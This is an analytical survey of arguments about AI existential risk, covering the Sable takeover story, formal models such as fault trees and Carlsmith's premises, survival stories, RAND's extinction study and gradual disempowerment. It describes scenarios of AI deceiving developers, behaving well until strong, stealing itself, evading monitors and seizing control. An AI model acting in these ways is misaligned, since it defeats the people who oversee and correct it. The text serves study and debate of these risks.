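The probability someone gives a theory before a test is a weighted average of the probabilities they would give it after each possible result. So if bad behaviour by an AI would raise that probability, good behaviour must lower it. Suppose someone gives the theory a 50% chance, and thinks a test has an 80% chance of revealing bad behaviour if the theory is true and a 60% chance if it is false. Bad behaviour would raise the theory's probability to 57%, and good behaviour would lower it to 33%. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore call friendly behaviour weak evidence, but if they count blackmail as evidence for their theory, they must count an AI's refusal to blackmail anyone as at least some evidence against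 it.

S.K. argues that today's AI doesn't rebel because no current model could survive without people or take over, so it would gain nothing by trying. If that is right, optimists and pessimists both expect today's models mostly to behave well, and that good behaviour is weak evidence for either side. The optimists' belief that AI will stay safe as it gets stronger is then as untested as the pessimists' view. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, another response to the essay, agrees with Barnett and colleagues that a theory of doom needs evidence, and its author is wary of high probabilities of doom because pessimists' arguments differ so much.

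In other fields, people who can predict an outcome can usually predict some of what happens before it. Climate scientists can't predict the weather on a given day in 2100, but they can forecast average temperatures for that year, and for 2040 and 2070. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where to look for it next week. The pessimists should likewise be able to use their theory to predict which failures will become more common as AI improves.

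Barnett and colleagues also reject the comparison of training with evolution. Natural selection works on genes, which shape a brain only indirectly, whereas training adjusts every number in the model. They think training is more like bringing up a child, who usually absorbs the values of the surrounding culture. The difference is real, but precise adjustment doesn't guarantee the right goals, because developers reward behaviour, and two models with different goals can behave identically in training and differently afterwards.

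The claim that engineers get only one try is easier to test. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AI can sometimes resist control but can't take over. They compare such AI to Microsoft, which would be hard for anyone to shut down but can't conquer the world. If engineers keep catching and fixing failures throughout that period, their methods will look more likely to work on stronger systems.

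Yudkowsky and Soares respond with a story about enslaving young dragons. How fast the dragons grow up makes little difference, because the adults will look at one another and roast you. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them safer. But the story points to a real difficulty, since an AI that knows it is weak has a reason to behave until it is strong. A good record in the middle period would therefore be convincing only if engineers could also find failures that an AI was trying to hide.

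### Three unsettled questions

Kraus takes the book more seriously than Barnett and colleagues do, but thinks it leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in taking over, and what will happen before anyone builds superhuman AI.

On alignment, he argues that today's AI could help researchers make the next generation safe. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI smart enough to solve the problem would be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell which proposed solutions are right. Kraus finds it hard to rule out an AI that is capable enough to help and safe enough to use. Even a little help could matter if each generation helped make the next one safe, but it would have to keep working on systems that could take over.

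He also reads the Sable story as a list of chances to stop Sable. Developers could guard their models better, laboratories could tighten security, and cheap AI systems could watch the more powerful ones for signs of plotting. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that Sable has many other options, and that nobody would know how to keep the watchers on humanity's side either. How well some precautions work depends on how an AI takes over. Better security would make it harder for Sable to steal itself, but would help less against the AI in AI 2027, which takes over without leaving the company. Monitoring would help in both cases if people could trust the monitors.

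Kraus's last objection is that the world in the story hardly reacts to events. When Sable finishes training, it can prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Yet its developers do no real safety testing, and nobody later suspects that an AI started the plague. In the real world, people used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and by then METR was using Anthropic's internal data to assess how fast Anthropic's models were improving. That is more scrutiny than Sable gets, though it doesn't show that anyone could stop a dangerous system. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that public alarm may grow, but they think humanity responds badly to shocks.

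### "How exactly?"

People who ask how an AI would kill everyone often hear that the method doesn't matter, because a superintelligence would find one. If they point out problems with a suggested method, such as tiny robots, they hear that they have missed the point. Some suspect that this answer confuses capability with power. A common definition of intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. If a superintelligence has that ability to an extreme degree, it can overcome any obstacle by definition, and there is no need to explain how it would get weapons or factories.

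Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, describes meeting the same objection in conversation. When he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals, someone asked whether this made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Political leaders get their power largely from institutions and other people's cooperation, which cleverness alone doesn't provide. A reader of Patel's original post replied that an AI needs people less because it can copy itself and share memories between copies, so a single AI is a collective. That would help it organise, but the copies would still need computers and electricity.

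Knowing the likely routes would also help people block them. If the easiest way to kill billions of people is with a disease, guarding laboratories is worthwhile even if other ways exist, because an AI that has to use a slower or more visible method gives people more time to notice it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that many routes lead to the same end, but that is a better reason to expect the end than to avoid studying the routes.

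Some people refuse to describe the possible routes they have thought of, because they don't want to spread the ideas or add them to the text that companies use to train AI. This precaution is sensible for weapon instructions, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the routes would work, so they should give a hidden list very little weight. Security researchers often report software flaws privately to someone who can verify and fix them. People with a dangerous idea could do the same, and publish only the kind of defence needed against it.

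### Two paths without a sequence

The same gap appears in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, a September 2026 explainer published after AI researchers publicly acknowledged a chance that AI would kill off humanity within a decade. Axios names two broad paths, in which people either use AI as a weapon or lose control of it. It then lists things a rogue AI might do, such as copying itself, resisting shutdown, developing biological weapons, attacking infrastructure or centralising power.

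These are possible parts of a causal chain, but Axios doesn't put them in order or explain how any of them would lead to everyone's death. A cyberattack could cripple a country's power supply and kill many people without coming close to causing extinction. Axios also mentions AI that makes weapons for "nefarious actors", which mixes the two paths, because an AI that helps a terrorist may be doing what its user wants.

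Much of the rest is about p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Axios reports estimates ranging from Hinton's 10–20% to the 99.99% given by the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. It notes that some people mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. It also quotes Hinton as saying that anybody who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

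Axios is more informative about what AI still can't do well enough to cause a catastrophe. AI would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Researchers can test each of these abilities separately, without knowing which route an AI would take.

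## Formal models of how AI could end humanity

In May 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen asked for something more rigorous than lists and stories on Russ Roberts's podcast, EconTalk. According to the show's summary, which Cowen (2023) shared in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he thinks people who expect AI to destroy humanity need to make a more convincing case. He told Roberts that he had asked many well-informed people for a "mathematical model of this process of how the world is supposed to end". Researchers have many models of epidemics and climate change, which they test against data, but Cowen said that for AI "there isn't a single model done".

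### Answers to Cowen

Readers of two online forums tried to answer him in *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*. One had built a small simulation in which AI becomes better aligned at first, then rapidly less aligned once it can deceive people faster than they can improve their oversight. He sent it to Cowen and said they both agreed it was "cool, but not actual evidence".

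Another reader offered $300 for a model of a narrower question, how much an AI gains by working on its own improvement. In the video game Factorio, mining machines produce the materials for more mining machines, so their number grows exponentially until the ore runs out. A compiler, the software that turns a programmer's code into a working program, can also make itself more efficient, but nobody expects its power to grow explosively. The two cases differ in how much each improvement helps with the next, which the AI Futures Project later tried to capture with M and β. As a sanity check, the reader suggested that a model needs more work if it implies that a self-improving AI should have destroyed humanity in 1982.

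Some readers thought Cowen was asking for the wrong thing. One imagined trying to model, ten million years ago, the threat that the descendants of chimpanzees would pose to ground sloths. There was no trend in sloth deaths to extrapolate, and the right answer would have required a speculative story about apes inventing weapons. In the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the thread, a reader argued that the technology is so uncertain that any model would be "pretense of knowledge". A more moderate reply was that a good model would use equations for technical questions, and war games or expert judgement for political ones. Nobody has an equation, for example, for whether a government will build nuclear weapons. But an economist would probably want a model of the incentives of companies, regulators and the AI systems themselves, rather than a survey of experts.

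Formal models of how AI could end humanity already existed when Cowen said nobody had made one, but he was right that none could be tested against data the way epidemiologists test theirs.

### A fault tree

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016), published seven years before the podcast, uses a fault tree, a kind of diagram that engineers use to work out how a nuclear power plant could fail. The disaster is at the top, and each layer below it contains the events that could combine to cause the layer above. Events joined by an AND gate must all happen, while any one is enough if they are joined by an OR gate.

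In their scenario, people create a "seed AI" that can improve its own hardware or software. It produces a series of more intelligent AIs, ending in a superintelligence powerful enough to dominate the world, which then causes a catastrophe. This requires six conditions, all joined by AND gates:

1. Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
2. Somebody builds a seed AI.
3. Containment fails.
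4. People fail to make the AI's goals safe.
5. The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely.

Preventing any one of the six prevents this kind of catastrophe, so the tree also lists places to intervene. For example, developers could make containment less likely to fail by confining an AI to answering questions or by using other AIs to police it.

OR gates matter further down, because several projects might each be able to build a seed AI. If three projects each had an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Shutting down one project would only reduce it to 36%.

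Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities because they considered many of the inputs too uncertain to quantify without much more research. Their fault tree covers only an AI that improves itself and seizes control, not the gradual ways people might lose control. Some of its conditions are also so broad that they could leave major steps unexplained, even if the tree's logic is sound. "Containment fails", for example, covers nearly everything Sable does in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, from stealing a copy of itself to overpowering humanity.

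### Chains of premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considered AI that is highly capable, makes and carries out plans, and understands what it could gain by having power over people. He broke the argument that such AI is an existential risk into six premises about what will happen by 2070, and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true.

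| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Building such AI becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| AI that won't seek power is much harder to build than AI that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some AI seeks power and does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
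| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith later raised his total to more than 10%. Small changes to the probability of each premise are enough to produce an increase that large. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five premises raises the total from 5% to 12%, and subtracting ten from each lowers it to 1.8%.

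Sammy Martin, Lonnie Chrisman and Aryeh Englander turned Carlsmith's chain of premises into software in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023). Users can change the probabilities, enter ranges instead of single figures, and see which premises most affect the final probability. The probabilities for the early premises can come from other models, such as forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability. Someone still has to judge how likely the later premises are, such as whether a misaligned AI could do irreversible damage.

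The simplest version of the argument has only four premises:

1. People will build superintelligent AI.
2. It will act like an agent, pursuing long-term goals.
3. People won't be able to align it.
4. A misaligned superintelligence will kill everyone or do something similarly bad.

If each of the four premises has a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of catastrophe is 1/16, or about 6%. Chances of 50%, 60%, 30% and 70% also give about 6%. This version is attractive because it doesn't require certainty about any premise. Someone who thinks the danger is below one in a thousand has to find at least one premise very unlikely, or give all four less than 18%.

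But people often say 50% when they have no idea, and then the result depends mainly on how many premises the writer chose. At 50% per premise, an argument with two premises gives 25% and one with eight gives 0.4%. Being unsure that engineers can align an AI is also not a reason to think the odds are even. A sceptic might add that other kinds of safety come in degrees. Cars became safer through many partial improvements, and partly aligned AI might be safe enough for humanity to survive.

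### The multiple-stage fallacy

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky warned that anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. His example was an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By the time Trump had passed the first four, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put Trump's chance at 74%.

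Yudkowsky identifies three mistakes. People often fail to imagine how different the world would be if the earlier stages had gone well. A Trump who had already won four stages was a much stronger candidate than the one Silver had in mind in 2015. People also forget that an event may not need every stage, because it can happen another way. And they avoid extreme probabilities. To match the markets, Silver would have had to give Trump something like 90% for one remaining stage and 80% for the other, which would have sounded overconfident.

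The standard reply is that the product rule is a theorem, so if the result is wrong, one of the inputs must be wrong, and a critic should say which. Yudkowsky also called Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) works an egregious example of the fallacy, but several readers couldn't find the errors in it. One complained that giving the method a bad name lets people dismiss an estimate without examining it. Another quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who said that its best forecasters broke questions into stages all the time.

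Kaufman's estimate does show how hard the first mistake is to avoid. He gave about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did, a likely reason would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also be more likely to develop a way to revive people. To get the total right, he would have had to re-estimate the chance of each later step on the assumption that all the earlier ones had succeeded.

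Carlsmith's chain is open to the same doubt, even though he conditions each premise on the ones before. His fifth premise assumes that AI systems have already done more than $1 trillion of damage by seeking power. That would mean people are worse at controlling AI than many had hoped, which makes total loss of control more likely, but the damage would also put every government on alert, which makes total loss of control less likely. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger, and Carlsmith's 40% estimate for this premise has to account for both.

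Listing alternative routes to extinction can mislead people into overestimating the risk. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a total of 65%, and fifty give more than 99%. So a pessimist can raise the total by thinking of more routes, just as a sceptic can lower it by thinking of more stages. In both cases, slight errors in the individual estimates compound.

### Stories in which humanity survives

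In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) ask instead what steps would lead to humanity's survival. They start from an argument with two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one premise must be false, and they describe four main ways a premise could be false.

| Survival story | What happens | Main difficulty |
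|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough | AI has improved fast and can help to improve itself |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans research into more powerful AI | Each country or company gains by continuing while others stop |
| Alignment | Powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy us | AI and people may compete for resources, and people plan to control AI |
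| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous AI | Safeguards must be almost perfect for a very long time |

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. With t, c, a and o for the chances that each one succeeds, given that the ones before it have failed:

P(doom) = (1 − t) × (1 − c) × (1 − a) × (1 − o)

Cappelen and colleagues work this out for several imaginary forecasters:

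| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

They think the strong optimist is unreasonable, given the difficulties each story faces, and that the risk is at least 5%. Suppose you are 80% sure that a plateau will save us. To keep the total risk below 5%, you also need to be at least 75% sure that alignment or oversight will work if there is no plateau. (They also consider someone who gives each story between 5% and 25%, and put that person's range at 24–81%. The lower figure should be 32%.)

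These numbers aren't comparable with Carlsmith's. His estimate runs only to 2070, whereas Cappelen and colleagues look ahead a few thousand years and count near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as doom. Much of their pessimism about oversight comes from the long period, because a 0.1% risk each year compounds to about 63% over a thousand years.

That calculation assumes the risk stays constant. If it were 10% in the first century and halved every century after that, the total risk would never exceed about 19%. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety won't improve so smoothly, because AI will sometimes gain new abilities faster than people develop methods for controlling them, and that a few such periods could be enough to destroy us. That is a good reason to doubt a steady decline, but it is hard to know how often such periods would occur over thousands of years of future technology.

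Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, thinks that someone with no idea how well the four layers of protection work should give a higher probability of doom than the calculation first suggests, because the layers are related. For example, suppose all four layers have the same chance of failing, and it is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. The first layer then has a 50% chance of failing. Each failure is evidence that the remaining layers are weak too, so the chances of failure for the next three rise to 67%, 75% and 80%. The chance of doom is therefore 20%, rather than the 6.25% that comes from giving every layer a 50% chance of failing. Yudkowsky's warning about surprises also applies here, although the surprise in this case is bad news.

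#### Who has to explain what?

Cappelen and colleagues say their approach shifts the burden of proof to people who dismiss the risk, who must explain how humanity will survive. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, points out that the approach starts by assuming powerful AI will destroy humanity and asks what could save us, whereas most debates start by assuming humanity will survive and ask what could go wrong.

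The moderate optimist's 6.25% is also the result of the four-premise argument with 50% for each premise, because a survival story is roughly the negation of a premise in the argument for doom. However, futures nobody has thought of count as survival in a chain of premises leading to extinction, but as doom in a list of survival stories.

Leonard Dung makes this objection in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*. His example of an overlooked future is one with many superhuman AIs, where the aligned ones keep the misaligned ones in check. He concludes that survival stories give an upper limit on the risk and that direct arguments for doom may give a lower limit.

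In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their figure is an upper limit and add Dung's example as a fifth story. In that example, each AI has a 30% chance of being aligned, so if there is only one, humanity has a 30% chance of surviving. But if there are many and they bargain, the aligned 30% might secure about 30% of the world's resources, enough for people to survive. This reasoning fails if the AIs fight instead, or if the misaligned ones are stronger.

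They doubt that any other omissions matter much. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. It would be odd if the friend stayed away for some other reason. But people know why guests miss parties because they have been to many, and nobody has similar experience with superintelligence. If there is a 20% chance that something not on the list would save us after everything else had failed, the estimated risk falls by a fifth. A strong pessimist would still be worried, and a moderate optimist's estimate would fall from 6.25% to 5%.

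Svarc, another critic, asks whether the difficulties Cappelen and colleagues raise are serious enough to rule out a 90% chance for any of the survival stories. He defends alignment in particular, arguing that conflicting goals don't have to lead to destruction, since countries often have them without wiping each other out. Cappelen and colleagues answer that countries deter one another because they are roughly comparable in power, and people might have no way to deter a superintelligence.

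It is fair to shift the burden of proof to confident optimists, because they must be relying on at least one of these stories and should be able to say which. But not every weakness in the stories should be treated as evidence for doom. Someone can doubt that any particular safeguard will last for thousands of years and still have no good reason to think that powerful AI destroys humanity by default.

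Choosing a survival story also affects what people should do now. Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI in 2030 that could destroy a city. A safety system stops it, so nobody is alarmed enough to ban further research, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the safety system and destroys humanity. They don't recommend causing accidents or letting them happen. But they argue that if a ban is our best hope, people should prepare to use an accident or a near miss to win support for one.

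### Starting from the means of extinction

In 2025, researchers at RAND, an American organisation that studies national security, started from the other end of the causal chain. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* examines whether an AI that tried to kill everyone could succeed. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered.

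They examined whether nuclear war, disease or climate change could cause extinction, and didn't count the collapse of civilisation. A disaster that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team concluded that nuclear weapons and ordinary climate change would probably leave survivors, even if an AI made the climate change worse. They couldn't rule out extinction through disease or deliberate damage to the climate, though either would be immensely difficult to bring about.

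An AI would need four things to succeed, according to Vermeer:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep going after society collapsed, without people to maintain it.

If any of the four were missing, the attempt would fail. But Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. The team identified what would still have to happen, but they neither found a complete route they considered conclusive nor showed that none exists.

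The requirement that an AI be able to manage without people matches Lifland's explanation of why the AI in AI 2027 waits until 2030. The requirement that it aim for extinction is more doubtful. People have driven many species extinct by taking over their habitat, without wishing to destroy them, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to treat us similarly. Vermeer says none of RAND's scenarios could happen by accident, but the team didn't study an AI that uses the planet for something else. They also considered only known dangers, so the study can't rule out new ones that a superintelligence might invent.

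The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that campaigns on such risks, objects that an AI could take control first and kill people later. Once people had permanently lost control, the AI would have no deadline and could use simple methods. This would make the last step easier to explain, but it would shift the difficulty to explaining how the AI took control.

Accounts that work forward from today's AI tend to have the opposite gap. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) notes a lack of concrete, step-by-step accounts of how AI could get from its present abilities to threatening humanity, and maps six kinds of risk from a hazard through an event to its consequences. But Chin counts events that kill several million people as catastrophes, so a complete pathway to catastrophe can still end far short of extinction.

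Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis published in October, concentrate on that gap. They separate human extinction from the irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but never regain influence over their future. For routes that pass through a disaster, they give this illustrative sequence:

1. An AI system, or people using one, starts a dangerous process.
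2. The process has serious effects in the real world.
3. Those effects spread widely.
4. Attempts to stop them fail.
5. The result is a catastrophe for civilisation as a whole.
6. People can't preserve or rebuild what they need.
7. The loss becomes permanent.

Each step needs its own argument, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the rest. A model that deceives its developers in a test may tell us something about how the sequence could start, for example, but nothing about whether survivors could rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki express the later part of the sequence as:

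P(catastrophe and permanent loss) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q)

Q is the chance of avoiding all three permanent outcomes once the catastrophe has happened. If the chance of a catastrophe is 20% and Q is 95%, the risk of a permanent outcome from these routes is 1%. Someone who argues only about the 20% leaves out how likely the catastrophe is to end humanity rather than cause a terrible century. Gradual disempowerment needs a separate term because it might happen without a catastrophe.

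Sienicki and Sienicki don't fill in these numbers or describe one complete route to extinction. They chose to set out conditions and possible defences without giving instructions, and they say that many proposed scenarios depend on abilities AI hasn't yet shown or on social conditions that may never arise. RAND's team asked whether known means could kill everyone and produced a list of requirements. Sienicki and Sienicki offer something closer to a template, which a forecaster would have to complete with a specific AI, a specific disaster and a reason why nobody recovers.

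### Where the numbers come from

Carlsmith asked other researchers to review his report and put their own probabilities on his six premises. Their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from Nate Soares. Because they all used the same model, they could see which premises they disagreed about, but they couldn't use it to determine who was right.

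Newer tools make such comparisons easier. *We made a map of the doom debate* (Herrington) presents a tree of ways AI could threaten humanity, built at the 2026 AI Safety Camp. Users enter their own probabilities and can see how much changing one assumption would change their total. This helps them find the step where new evidence would matter most to them, but the tree doesn't provide that evidence.

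METR's measurements of how quickly AI is improving provide data for the early links in the extinction story, but nobody has comparable data on whether a superintelligence would have dangerous goals or escape containment. Writing those links as equations doesn't solve this problem by itself. Sienicki and Sienicki define a "capability–control gap" as the capabilities of AI minus society's capacity to control it, but they acknowledge that neither has an agreed unit, so nobody can yet calculate the gap.

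By September 2026 Cowen was asking for a different kind of test, challenging people who worry about AI to make predictions that someone could invest in (Yglesias 2026, *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*). Yglesias replied that the investment advice he had received from such people was mostly optimistic, and that some of it, such as buying Nvidia shares, had paid off well. That advice was a bet on the first link, that companies would keep building more powerful AI, and it would have made the same money if the AI turned out to be harmless. No one could profit from a bet on the last link, human extinction, because no one would be alive to collect.

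## Loss of human control through ordinary adoption

In AI 2027 and the Sable story, an AI deliberately takes power. Other writers expect people to hand power to AI systems that mostly do what their users ask, through many decisions that each look sensible. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of this account. It argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its institutions even if AI's abilities never jump suddenly and no AI plots against people.

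### Why institutions serve people

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that institutions need human work, and so have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. This is easy to overlook because it has been true of every society.

In the United States, about 60% of output goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies pay people, whose spending largely determines what companies produce. If AI does the work, most of the money no longer goes to workers, and they lose much of their influence over what the economy makes.

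Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator depends on police officers who could refuse an order, whereas automated forces might not refuse. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less answerable to them. Drago and Laine's "intelligence curse" is the worry that AI could have the same effect. But this outcome isn't inevitable, since Norway grew rich on oil and stayed democratic. It was already a democracy when it found the oil, and it still taxes wages.

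Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that destroyed its followers usually died out with them, but AI can write and spread ideas without human help. Kulveit and colleagues cite "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People posted their conversations with it online, the posts became training data, and other companies' models could imitate it after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it shows how a pattern can spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

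### How each loss makes the others worse

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections that can help voters, markets and governments check one another can also do harm. Voters can use the state to restrain companies, but companies can also lobby the state and advertise to voters, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

Fixing one problem can also create another. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to give everyone an income. People have money again, but they depend on the government for it, and the government no longer needs their taxes. A later government could cut the payments without losing much revenue.

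Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably but control a shrinking share of the economy. If human incomes tripled while the economy grew a hundredfold, people's share would fall by 97%. This loss would be hard to notice because life would be improving by the usual measures. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food, housing or basic freedoms.

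### Small failures and a final trigger

In Kulveit and colleagues' account, institutions keep functioning but no longer serve people. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes institutions that break down. She calls a risk decisive if it comes from one abrupt event, such as a takeover by superintelligence, and accumulative if smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse from which society can't recover.

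Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth, and fake videos and propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. People don't trust their governments, governments can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

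Like Minsky's and Kindleberger's accounts of financial crises, Kasirzadeh's account describes growing fragility and then a trigger. It also shares their weakness, because she recommends watching for critical thresholds but doesn't say where they are. She considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as Covid-19 showed. That explains why a collapse would spread, but not why it would be permanent. Covid-19 reached almost every country, and most economies recovered within a few years.

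### From business letters to starvation

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, set out to answer people who ask how AI could kill everyone. Their decision tree asks whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, who. They give an example for each answer:

| Who intends to kill | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody | A machine economy displaces farming, and people starve |
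| States | Automated drone fleets escalate border clashes into a world war |
| Institutions | A robotics company fighting governments releases a deadly pathogen |
| Individuals | Terrorists rehearse a global attack in simulated worlds |
| AI itself | AI systems that no longer need people use them as fuel and building material |

The tree covers every possible case only because of how it divides them, so its completeness doesn't show how likely any of them is.

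The unintentional case starts with language models handling business correspondence in many industries by 2026. Humanoid robots become common from 2027. People befriend them and argue about whether they are sentient, and more and more places give them legal rights. Politicians follow their AI advisers' recommendations, and some countries let AI systems hold office. In 2030 robots join the workforce as legal persons. They soon earn and spend most of the money, and people become a minority of voters. Landowners find that solar panels and other infrastructure for machines pay better than crops, so food runs short. Machines kill the people who revolt, and most of the others starve within a few years.

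The first step is close to what companies already do. The weakest step is the grant of legal rights. The story depends on it, because without legal rights robots couldn't own property or vote, and their earnings would go to human owners. But lawmakers in many countries would have to make their own voters a minority within a few years, and do so in public, which also makes this one of the easiest steps to stop.

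### How one company's decisions become hard to reverse

Suppose a supermarket chain with $10 billion in annual sales and $300 million in profit uses AI to help choose its suppliers. Letting the AI place orders without human approval would save 2% of sales, or $200 million. If a rival of the same size does this first and cuts its prices by 2%, the chain has to match the cut. It must then give up human approval too or let its profit fall to $100 million, even though nobody at either company wants people to lose control.

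| Link | What drives it | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers stop checking the AI's orders | Lower costs | Competition, if people working with AI outperform AI alone; a law requiring every chain to keep human approval |
| The chain can no longer buy without AI | No reason to train buyers | Competition, if an AI failure ruins chains with no trained staff; a law requiring backup staff |
| Suppliers and banks deal only at machine speed | Automated companies prefer automated partners | A law guaranteeing that people can pause or cancel deals |
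| The state comes to rely on taxes from automated companies | Wages and income tax shrink | Voters, while elections still change policy |
| People can't take the decisions back | Switching off the AI would empty the shelves and cut public revenue | Voters, if they accept those costs and the state still obeys them |

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI working alone. Competition may therefore replace many workers at first while still leaving people a say in decisions.

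Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people can delegate work without being disempowered as long as they keep the right to decide, other ways of getting the work done, and institutions that can change the arrangement. When the buyers first stop checking orders, the company's directors can reverse the decision in an afternoon, but reversing it becomes much harder once nobody there knows how to buy food.

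Kulveit and colleagues propose rules that would interrupt such a chain, including compulsory human oversight, limits on what AI can own and taxes on AI revenue. But they describe limits on AI's influence as stopgaps. The more money a rule costs companies, the more they gain by getting around it, and countries with strict rules may fall behind others. The concern about falling behind is weaker for supermarkets, which compete mostly within one country, than for armies or chipmakers.

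Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit et al. and Kasirzadeh describe the feedback that worsens the loss of control but not the feedback that could slow it. People who lose jobs or freedoms organise, as when English textile workers smashed machines in 1811–12 and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023. The European Union, China and the United States also regulate AI differently, so a uniform worldwide loss of control is unlikely. If enough people expect to lose control, they may act early enough to prevent it.

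These are good reasons to expect conflict, but the resistance may not succeed. Jedlička concedes that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived effect, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the people in power. Strikes work because employers need the workers, so resistance is most likely to succeed before AI can replace those workers.

### Do owners and leaders lose power too?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts that most people could lose power but doubts that everyone would. If wages disappear, income goes to the people who own the companies and machines. Even if AI systems earned money, governments could tax it. The leaders of a few countries and AI companies would have strong reasons to stay in charge, and honest AI would warn them if they were losing control. Davidson guesses that if developers learn to align AI, a future in which nobody has power is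 about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Jan Kulveit replied that formal power can become meaningless. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king no longer decides what they collect or how to spend it. Another reader answered that English kings hadn't lost power quietly, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. The example therefore only partly supports Kulveit, because later monarchs gave up their remaining powers peacefully but knew what had happened to those who resisted.

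A second, stronger reply is that people who lose their savings today can still work. Once nobody will pay for human work, people will have nothing to fall back on if they lose their property, and they will keep it only if the state protects it.

Davidson also tried to build the best case for the theory he was criticising. In his scenario, companies sell AI that flatters people because truthful AI makes the companies look bad. More people come to believe that AI should inherit the future, and rival governments can't agree to slow down because they can't verify each other's AI systems. He found this scenario more coherent than he had expected, but still thought changes that large were unlikely.

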